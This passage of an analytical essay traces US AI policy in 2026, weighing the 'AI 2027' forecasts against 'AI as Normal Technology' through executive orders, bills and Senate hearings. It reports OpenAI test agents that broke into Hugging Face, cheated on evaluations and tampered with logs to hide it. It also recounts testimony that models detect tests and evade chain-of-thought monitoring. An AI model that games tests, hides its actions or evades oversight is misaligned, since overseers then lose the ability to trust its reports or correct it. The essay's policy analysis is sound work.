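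The remaining request comes closest to "AI 2027". The members wanted agencies to watch for sudden jumps in what models can do, including in AI research. They mentioned "successor model development", which could leave the government much less time to respond and make the theft of a model's weights more dangerous. In the scenario, Agent-2 is stolen at such a moment. But the letter does not name the scenario, and its footnotes cite Anthropic and OpenAI, news reports of unauthorised people getting into Mythos through a contractor, and two papers from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

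"AI as Normal Technology" does not appear in the letter either, although most of the requests concern resilience. The signatories avoided the dispute over timing, saying agencies had to recognise important capabilities when they appeared, "regardless of how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance". Supporters of either work could sign that statement, so the letter's argument does not depend on either one.

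### Normal for the economy, abnormal for safety

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published a week before the letter, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called "AI as Normal Technology" "one of the best and wisest pieces of writing" he had seen about AI, then asked what would follow if the paper was wrong.

Thompson thought the economic evidence supported Narayanan and Kapoor so far. Three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, American growth was average and unemployment was under 5%. Jobs and wages had risen even for radiologists, whom AI had seemed likely to replace. It is also normal for a new technology to bring bubbles, monopolies, a dangerous period before regulators catch up, and a contest between attackers and defenders, such as the one between lockpicks and locks.

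He was much more worried about safety. AI models gain abilities that their developers did not foresee, and he thought this made AI different from earlier technologies. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, he says he can understand a plan to treat AI as abnormal, which "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. He then concluded that AI is abnormal.

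Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute that many readers share Thompson's mixed view, and that their own two conclusions rest on different arguments. They expect slow effects on jobs because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. They think societies can manage misuse because defenders can use AI too, and because people can strengthen the systems that attackers target. They acknowledge that a criminal can attack a hospital without waiting for it to reorganise. An official who felt reassured about Mythos because adoption is slow would therefore be misapplying the essay.

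Thompson had not said what made a regulation extraordinary, so Narayanan and Kapoor gave three marks: acting on harms nobody has demonstrated, restricting people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypassing the normal process of government. Precaution is harder to justify when something less restrictive would work. A ban on releasing a model restricts the company and its ordinary customers, while the hacker it is meant to stop may find another tool. A president who acts by emergency declaration or executive order avoids the usual democratic checks. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the case for it needs to be.

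This is a useful test, but the mark about responsibility covers a lot of ordinary regulation. Chemical suppliers have to check who is buying ingredients for explosives, although the suppliers do not carry out the attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor's biosecurity proposals include better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which adds work for laboratories that have done nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this is only one mark and that the burden is small. In that case, the size of the burden matters at least as much as who bears it.

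"AI as Normal Technology" objects to nonproliferation mainly because it is brittle. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have needed a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can catch up within months. One technical breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat the whole system, and the damage would be worse in a country that had neglected its other defences.

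Narayanan and Kapoor also spell out their earlier warning that enforcement would have to grow harsher. In their view, a government would end up restricting openly released models and even paid access to the best closed ones. They ask supporters where they would stop, and whether officials would have to approve every new model or control where AI researchers could travel.

Some history supports their position. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It argued that encryption would help criminals. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. But Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the country accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

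### Their proposals and their admission

Narayanan and Kapoor compare Mythos with earlier cybersecurity tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. For years these tools have been far better than people at finding flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders can see inside their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier changes were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could knock the largest shopping sites and search engines offline.

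The comparison with fuzzers is weak because someone who finds a flaw with a fuzzer still needs considerable skill to exploit it, whereas Anthropic said Mythos could also write the exploit. If that is right, Mythos adds the most at the step where older tools helped attackers least. Fuzzers protected people because every defender could have one, but most defenders could not get Mythos.

Narayanan and Kapoor want experts to use AI to probe the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government offices, as technology companies already do for themselves. They would also extend bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, well beyond technology firms. They call Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected defenders access to Mythos, important but insufficient.

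Their biosecurity proposals start from the fact that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text, as well as instructions. Governments can make an attack harder without controlling AI, by tracking dangerous materials and screening DNA orders. They can also use AI to assess how risky new compounds are, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these safeguards by trying to make something dangerous with AI's help. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

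Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming". Improving it would require Congress to pass laws and provide money, and agencies to work together and quickly warn thousands of local organisations. They write that the federal government is bad at this after decades in which more and more people have gained the power to block decisions. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because a president can do it alone, and more satisfying, because those companies created the risk. They also note that the letter to Cairncross was still "just a letter".

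A letter from Senate Democrats supports the admission. They asked the Department of Homeland Security for a plan against AI-enabled hacking by 1 July. They also pointed out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead federal agency for such attacks, had been without a Senate-confirmed director for all of Trump's second term. Trump had not named a nominee.

This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's case harder to act on. If the government cannot build resilience in time, an official may sensibly choose a worse but feasible policy. They recognize that temptation, but they propose repairing ordinary policymaking, which would take much longer than a few months.

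### What a few months are worth

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so limits on release cannot keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for long. Evidence from that spring partly supports them. GPT-5.5 reached about the same level as Mythos within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 was also closed, so this shows how quickly a competitor can catch up more than how soon anyone will be able to download the same ability. It also shows that one company's restraint has little effect if the others do not join it.

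But a short lead can still be useful. Suppose an open model as skilled as Mythos appears six months after it. A browser maker that gets Mythos in the first week can find flaws, fix them and send an automatic update to most of its users well before then, which might remove a large share of the flaws an attacker would find. A rural hospital with a 15-year-old scanner that nobody can update gains almost nothing from the six months, unless someone pays for a new scanner or disconnects the old one from the network.

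The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. If nobody outside the AI company can use the model, the delay is mostly wasted. In April, Axios reported that CISA did not have access to Mythos. Latta and his colleagues cited the story when they asked for the agency to get access. The White House had also reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to give more people access. Policies like these can keep a model from attackers for a while without preparing defenders for when attackers get it.

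At the AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months, the best models would be able to handle tasks about 2.4 times as long after half a year, just as open models reached the level of today's best models. Defenders would have to start again with each new generation, and a temporary delay would become permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about that kind of permanence, though a standing system of early access is much less intrusive than a ban.

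A lead of a few months helps less in biology than in software. A company can fix a browser in days, but Congress would probably need years to pass a DNA screening law and see it enforced. Their advice to begin now is stronger for biology, because the work will take longer than any lead is likely to last.

On cybersecurity, the two sides are closer than Thompson's word "extraordinary" suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run. Writing when the executive order was only a rumour, they rated voluntary testing before release low on their scale and thought it could give defenders more time if done well. They reject using the delay as a substitute for preparation.

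### The executive order of 2 June

The order nearly failed. The White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign it in May, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies. He also pointed out that they were already letting the government test their models.

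Another source said that Trump hated regulation and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Opponents evidently associated the order with people who fear catastrophe from AI, but "doomers" covers far more people than the small "AI 2027" team.

Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* credited Bessent, Cairncross and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, with reviving it. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) noted that the text had hardly changed from the draft *Politico* published on 22 May. An analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences. The government would have up to 30 days with a model instead of 90 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and officials would have to consult the Commerce Department.

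Much of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns the government's own defences. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including access to the most capable models where appropriate. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would check newly discovered flaws and decide which to fix first. Latta and his colleagues had asked for something close to this three weeks earlier, but a draft already existed by then, so their letter cannot have been its origin.

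The order's targets also resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's list of badly defended institutions, but Trump provided no new money. He told his budget office to check whether existing grants had relevant funds. That is a weak way to protect thousands of hospitals and utilities, and it is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor had described.

The order's section on new models gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sending it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer would choose together. The order set no waiting period before public release.

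Kratsios had complained in January of an overemphasis on evaluating a handful of frontier models, but the new scheme focuses on those models. It selects them by capability, which avoids the problem he had found with Biden's fixed computing-power limit. It also gives the most important judgement to an intelligence agency, whereas CAISI had been testing models under agreements with the developers and publishing findings.

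On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings. If the reports were true, hospitals and banks would know less about the models they had to defend against, and outside researchers would find it harder to tell whether officials were reacting to real dangers.

The order mentions neither "AI 2027" nor "AI as Normal Technology". Trump wrote that advanced AI made the country stronger but introduced "new national security considerations". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) was more specific in a background sheet, warning that models could find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with very little human help. Anthropic and the UK institute had just reported those abilities. Their reports offer a direct explanation for the order,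 so there is little reason to look for the influence of either publication from the year before.

The administration also left a large gap, because under the order a developer may consult the government about a model still under development but does not have to. Dave Kasten, one of the policy analysts whose reactions Transformer collected, thought 30 days a reasonable compromise but asked what the government would learn about models that companies use internally. Anthropic had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew about it, he wrote. In "AI 2027", Agent-4 does its damage inside OpenBrain without being released.

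### Had the administration abandoned a sound policy?

Supporters of light regulation had begun complaining before Trump signed. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the White House "had it right the first time". Nobody had predicted the online businesses that grew when the government left the internet alone, he wrote, and officials could not predict the best uses of AI either. CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test new models. If better models were enough to make officials change course, he argued, they would impose even harsher rules when the next ones arrived.

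He was right that a policy should survive progress that everyone expected. The timing of Mythos was surprising, but officials who had read the Action Plan already knew that models might help hackers. Stating in advance what the government would do when models reached a given level of ability would have made panic less likely.

Londono's complaint applies more to some officials' talk of regulating AI like a drug than to the signed order. He approved of voluntary tests and opposed licensing. The order extends voluntary tests and says that nothing in its section on new models authorises mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein described the draft as about the most modest step the federal government could put in writing. They also warned that without settled rules, officials would get access to models through private deals, and that a government would regulate hastily after a serious attack.

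Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, objected more strongly. He thought the order was preparing "the infrastructure for a model licensing regime" and called it egregious to classify the details of a supposedly voluntary system. The secrecy matters because a company that wants government contracts and does not know where the threshold lies may feel unable to refuse. Ball had previously helped propose a similar period of early testing in Lawfare, so he did not oppose all checks before release.

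A clearer example of extraordinary intervention soon followed. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5, a week after the signing and had taken it offline by that Friday. According to Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), the Commerce Department had sent a private letter restricting foreign access, apparently because of concern that users could get around the model's safeguards. On that account, the intervention has all three of Narayanan and Kapoor's marks. Officials acted on an anticipated harm, restricted the company and its customers, and used a private letter instead of a public process. The episode shows that the order had not ended improvised control, but not that the voluntary scheme had failed, since officials still had seven weeks to design it.

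### Sacks and Krishnan leave

Sacks had left his post on 26 March, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the model cannot have been the reason he left. Reuters reported that his time as a special government employee had ended and that he would co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers. He still had enough influence to stop the signing in May, but not in June.

Sriram Krishnan, who in 2025 had called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", also left the White House. He said there would be no "FDA for AI", meaning an agency that must approve models before companies can sell them, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. The June order is consistent with that promise, but its clause on licensing limits only what officials may do under one section. Congress could still create such an agency, and the Commerce Department could restrict a model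 without one, as it had done with Anthropic.

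## July to December 2026: AI incidents bring the forecasters before the Senate

The executive order that Trump signed in June let companies decide whether to tell the government about models they were still testing. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Before the end of September, Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee why he thought something much worse could follow.

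### The attack and the first bills

Chris Painter, president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies AI models, described the attack at the September hearing (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of that more ambitious effort.

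Readers of "AI 2027" would have recognised the concealment, since Agent-4 also hides what it is doing from the people who built it. But OpenAI's agents were cheating on a test, while Agent-4 is working towards a successor that would serve it. OpenAI also disclosed its agents' part in the attack, whereas the public in the scenario learns about Agent-4 from a leak.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded within days by proposing an AI Kill Switch Act, according to a news report reposted by Lieu's office. The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that put lives or the economy at risk. The power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model does something risky that its developer did not intend.

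In June 2025, Moran asked Mark Beall and Jack Clark where the red line for self-improving AI was. Thirteen months later he was sponsoring a bill with a shutdown power in it. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed a real escape, and that attack is enough to explain it. "AI 2027" could also have influenced Moran, but nobody mentioned it at the 2025 hearing. The bill has a practical weakness, because the department can only shut down a model once somebody has noticed the problem, and OpenAI's agents had spent days covering theirs up.

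Most of Congress took longer to respond. In mid-September, Sanger and Volz reported in the *New York Times* article *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that until the week before, many lawmakers had thought about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres. Then Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had also worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned and accused both companies of professing deep concern while speeding towards superhuman systems. Democrats and some Republicans reacted with a flurry of proposals.

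Josh Hawley opened a subcommittee inquiry into OpenAI that week. In a letter to Sam Altman on 9 September, he wrote that the company had "redacted many important details" of the July incident and had been reckless to continue testing (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*). Senators from both parties sent the company separate questions (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). By 15 September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

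### From a forecast to a plan

By late July 2026, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project had published "AI 2040: Plan A", which recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence and verify that both comply. Kokotajlo told Kevin Frazier on a Lawfare podcast in August that the new scenario was "not a prediction, it's a recommendation".

Like the first, it starts in the present and goes forward year by year, except that the government follows the team's advice. Kokotajlo calls the method "scenario scrutiny". He said many ambitious plans for AI turn out to be unworkable when someone describes in detail how people would carry them out.

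In the plot, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027. AI then dominates the 2028 presidential election, with the candidates arguing over whether to race China through an intelligence explosion or make a deal. Superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one. Kokotajlo said that 2030 was later than he himself expected. It was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and the team wanted to vary the dates across its scenarios because it was uncertain about timing. Varying the dates is a sensible answer to readers who, like Sriram Krishnan, had taken the title "AI 2027" as a promise, although a hurried official could now conclude that the same people expect superintelligence in 2040.

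Rodriguez and Cox (2026) set out the terms of the deal in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Both countries would hold AI research to an ordinary pace, publish how they train their models, and let other companies and countries catch up. The deal would also be reversible. Computing power would keep growing during the delay, so if the deal collapsed after some years, the race would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much and go even faster. To prevent this, the two sides would destroy the data centres they had built since signing.

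Each country would regulate its own companies and could check on the other countries. Kokotajlo thinks this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments can declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. He thinks a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

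Narayanan and Kapoor would like Kokotajlo's aim of spreading AI widely, with no oligopoly controlling it. He said it would be much better if the companies automated other jobs first and their own last. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually in any case, whereas Plan A has governments hold research back so that everyone else can catch up. Even with research held back, the economy in Plan A roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs and the rest live on a "citizens' dividend". "AI as Normal Technology" does not allow for change on that scale in a decade.

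Their objection to nonproliferation also applies here. Plan A works as long as frontier AI needs enormous data centres, but a breakthrough that greatly reduced the computing power needed for training would let a small hidden project matter. The plan's openness adds to the risk, since publishing every advance in training would also help anyone outside the deal. Kokotajlo's point about smuggled chips only partly addresses this risk, because it holds only if the hidden project needs roughly as many chips as the others.

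The team puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares that to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but considers every alternative worse.

Frazier praised the plan's humility and its invitation to criticism, and said he would assign it to his students and have them try the method on their own ideas. He praised the method but did not endorse a treaty. Kokotajlo took more encouragement from a petition by about 1,000 employees of AI companies, who said that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate doing so. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had called this reasonable. The petition came out after "AI 2040", but he did not claim that the plan had prompted it. Neither Frazier nor the petitioners held office.

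Kokotajlo already regretted that in the scenario almost nothing important happens in American law until the deal with China. He now thought domestic regulation should come first, because there was plenty of demand for it at home and Beijing would be more likely to sign once Washington had begun restraining its own companies. He also told Rodriguez that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too.

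### Kokotajlo's testimony

Kokotajlo's five-minute statement to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), reflected that change of order. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who had resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He did not propose a treaty or mention either of his scenarios by name.

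He told the senators that AI systems already wrote almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies were starting to train them to do the rest of the research process. He gave the companies about a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028, and superintelligence would come later. In the spring of 2025, he had given Ross Douthat a guess of 2028. His forecast had since moved later and then back to roughly the same date, though the two milestones are not identical.

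He said the swarm that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand members. A company that automated its research would have swarms hundreds of times larger, about as large as the workforce of Agent-4 copies in "AI 2027". People who now manage AI workers would become more like a board of directors, relying on AI-written explanations of a company they no longer understood.

He argued that it would also become harder to notice when a model was pursuing its own goals. Models increasingly know when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in a test is a weaker guide to what they will do elsewhere. For several years researchers could follow a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, but that was becoming less reliable. Models that are superhuman hackers might also be able to destroy the evidence. He said the July agents had gone through alignment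 training and received reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests.

The agents' attempts to hide their cheating at least partly support the last of these points, but they do not show that any agent in the test was trying to take control from people. The agents were also caught, which favours Kokotajlo's opponents, although he would reply that nobody can count the cases that went unnoticed.

The first of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was that the industry be far more open. He complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He compared this to being asked to investigate a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped. Someone who considered AI an ordinary product could support this recommendation as readily as he did, since air crash investigators also need access to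 the wreckage.

His second recommendation went further. He said the government should intervene to reduce the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development, which recent estimates put at around half for each company. He argued that cutting the share to 10%, for example, would considerably slow the race to automate research, and that the companies could use the freed computing power to serve customers, do safety research and lower their prices.

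A cap on the share would not hold research back for long by itself. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 50 for research. The cap would cut that to 10. If the company's total then doubled every year, it would be back to 50 units of research in a little over two years under the same cap. That is still far less than it would have if it had kept using half, but the government would have to lower the cap repeatedly to stop research from growing.

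Someone would also have to decide what counts as research. A company that trains a model to run more cheaply is both serving its customers and improving its methods, and much safety work consists of training and testing new models. Kokotajlo suggested judging whether any such policy was working by whether the companies' progress towards automated research slowed down.

### "They're a product"

Hawley's remedy was to make AI companies pay for the damage their agents do, and he had announced a bill to that effect the day before the hearing. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He argued that a company should be responsible if it recklessly made a product that crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank.

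Hawley said he did not know whether the extinction warnings were accurate. He wanted to discuss how to hold companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world", MeriTalk reported in *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He suspected that the executives who gave such warnings wanted an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules, and he rejected both. Vance had voiced much the same suspicion that month and concluded that the companies should not get the regulation they were asking for, while Hawley concluded that they should be regulated in a way they had not asked for.

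His plan would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the subcommittee that criminal law often requires proof of intent, a standard written for people. He preferred strict liability when an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure, so that the company would pay however careful it had been. Under Hawley's standard, a hospital would have to show that the company had been reckless.

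Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, was more concerned with who sets the rules. He said there was a growing understanding that the country could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments, which might turn out to be "empty declarations". He also worried that nobody outside the companies knew how many incidents there had been. His position on transparency was close to Kokotajlo's, but METR's Painter had asked for the same thing at the hearing and several lawmakers backed his call, so it is hard to credit either witness in particular.

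The argument about China came up again. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Only Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the premise. He found it hard to believe that a government that restricts the internet and social media so severely would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

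Gallego's point is a good reason to expect China to impose some controls, but less reason to expect Beijing to slow its best laboratories, since a government can keep agents off public networks and still race to build better ones.

The hearing closed without agreement on next steps (Akshaya Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). Blumenthal asked there for support for the testing bill he and Hawley had introduced a year earlier. In October, Kokotajlo spoke again, remotely, at a New York City Council hearing. The council was considering whistleblower protections and a city-run "kill switch" (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*).

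### The White House

On 10 September a reporter had asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was concerned instead that the United States would be in a very bad position if it did not win. He stated this as a fact, whereas Vance had raised it as a question in Rome in 2025.

Sanger and Volz found people in the administration who thought it should do more about safety but did not want to cross him. Michael Garcia, who had left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in June, said that technology executives called the president when they heard of a policy they disliked, and that the policy was then changed or dropped. David Sacks's call in May, which delayed the signing of the executive order, fits Garcia's description.

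On 29 September, the day before the Senate hearing, Trump signed a safety accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams that run the controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Blumenthal replied that a company could simply stop being morally bound.

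By early December the companies had met officials to discuss the next steps and had promised to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). They wanted the independent committee, which will judge whether they keep to the accord, to meet by 31 January 2027. That committee has a more ordinary task than the Oversight Committee in "AI 2027", and it depends on the consent of the companies it judges.

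Trump had also shown little interest in an AI agreement with China. When he mentioned Xi Jinping's coming visit on 10 September, he talked about the state dinner. On 25 September, however, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is close to the narrow dialogue Beall had urged on the House in 2025 but far from Plan A, since two governments can tell each other about accidents without opening their data centres to inspection. Kokotajlo likens Plan A to the constant staff contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Second World War. A regular dialogue might in time lead to contacts of that kind, but nothing announced in September committed either side to slow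 down.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which was to coordinate federal policy on AI and keep America in the lead. It was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that Vance and Scott Bessent would be members. Vance was the most senior official known to have read "AI 2027", but he had rejected calls to slow down only weeks before.

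The Justice Department followed on 5 November with a Super Intelligence Task Force, its main point of contact with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the memorandum behind the task force. The quoted passage lists only dangers from people misusing AI: foreign states, international criminal gangs, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It does not mention an AI system acting against its developer, as had happened in July.

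In these names, "super intelligence" follows Trump's usage and means AI of every kind, including the models people already use, so the names don't show that the forecasters had won the argument in Washington. Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" or "SI" wherever the law allowed, and in November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) presented this as an attempt to improve the technology's image after the midterm elections, in which voters had made their dislike of it clear. A document's use of the term is therefore no evidence that its author expects superintelligence in Kokotajlo's sense.

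### Officials and defence readers

DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 2 September that, in a survey, dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents had served in the Defense Department or still did.

However, "dozens" could be a large share of sixty respondents or a small share of six hundred. The 10% threshold groups people who think disaster unlikely with those who expect it. Losing control could mean anything from an escape like the one in July to the end of human government. People worried about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it, and the total includes former officials, who no longer make government decisions. The survey is good evidence that the worry existed inside the national security establishment, but it doesn't show how common the worry was or whether "AI 2027" had contributed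 to it.

On 19 November the defence publication Defense One reported that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, attributed this to experts and explained that AI could speed up research, possibly creating a runaway loop. Both the year and the mechanism match "AI 2027". But "as soon as" describes the early end of a range, which is a weaker claim than the team's original one that 2027 was the most likely single year, and much weaker than a claim of an even chance. A Pentagon planner could reasonably write a contingency plan in response, but the article gives no reason to build a whole strategy around 2027.

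### What remained of the normal-technology position

The July attack was awkward for people who had called loss of control speculative. Kratsios had told the House in January that regulating undemonstrated harms could do more harm than good, and the attack demonstrated such a harm. The attack was less awkward for people who had said only that governments should treat AI like other dangerous products.

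Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and worked on AI policy under Biden, still held that view afterwards. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, he asked why officials should treat AI differently from other products when they think about its uses, harms and safety. He wanted them to focus more on incentives and accountability and less on special rules for each kind of system. He thought frontier models were getting too much of the attention, when most people would encounter AI in finance, health care, schools and jobs.

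Pascal also said he was concerned about truly autonomous agents and hoped the Hugging Face attack had been a wake-up call. His centre was working on what to do about powerful rogue agents. This is a considerable exception to his rule, because an ordinary product does not coordinate with hundreds of copies of itself to conceal a fault. But he can hold both views if the law for ordinary products is strict enough, since a duty to make products safe before selling them, or to pay when they fail, applies however unusual the fault is.

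Hawley's bill applies the same idea. He treated the agents as a faulty product even though he was chairing a hearing called "Rogue AI". Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2025 that liability suits AI better than rules that require officials to predict its risks, so Hawley gave Kokotajlo a platform but proposed a remedy closer to theirs. There is no sign that he took it from them, and the principle that people are liable for the damage they cause is much older than either work. Liability cannot be the whole answer for anyone who believes the "race" ending of "AI 2027", because it would leave no plaintiff to sue and no court able to enforce a judgment.

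Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, also told the hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker to the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. This is a good example of the resilience that "AI as Normal Technology" recommends, because the defence is cheap and works whatever model the attacker uses. Gaudette added that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

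In response to the employees' petition, the Institute for Progress, whose papers members of Congress had cited in their May letter to the national cyber director, tried to find measures that both sides could accept. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but are less sure how much such research would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. They set five conditions for any intervention. It should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have only small drawbacks or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. It should also not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

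The condition about cost is a stricter version of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that stay useful if one's assumptions are wrong, but Fist and colleagues apply it to the danger described in "AI 2027". Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion improbable could accept most of the policies that meet the condition, because they would be worth their cost even without one.

Kokotajlo's cap on research computing would have trouble passing. If automated research turned out to be harmless, the cap would have delayed better models unnecessarily, though customers might have had lower prices in the meantime. Fist and colleagues would also move resources from the riskiest research to safety and wider use of existing AI, but only after a company crossed a threshold set beforehand, and even then they are unsure this would do more good than harm. Kokotajlo wants to begin now, and the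 choice between the two plans depends on whether anyone would notice a company approaching the threshold. Fist and colleagues admit that much of the best information remains inside the companies and that automated research could speed up progress with little warning, so their plan requires the transparency they list first.

They want Congress to require incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and disclosure of how companies manage risk, but they do not want a law that makes companies publish their scientific results. They point to two bills. The FRONTIER Act, from July, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced the month before the attack, would cover internal models shown to be capable of greatly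 speeding up AI research. Both bills would cover the models that the June order left to the companies' discretion.

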